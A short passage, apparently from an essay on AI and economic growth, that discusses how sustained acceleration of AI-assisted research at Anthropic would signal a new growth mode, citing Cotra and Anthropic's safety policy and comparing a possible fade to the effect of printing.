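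The most reliable sign of a new growth mode would be acceleration that continues after the first easy gains. Cotra points out that ideas become harder to find, so AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to hold progress at its new pace. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as "dramatically accelerated progress", and a 60-fold increase would take almost six doublings. If the pace at Anthropic settles at twice its old rate, or falls back once the easier research tasks are automated, AI will look more like printing, whose effect on growth was real but later faded. If the pace doubles again and the other signs begin to appear outside the laboratories, a new growth mode will be much more likely.
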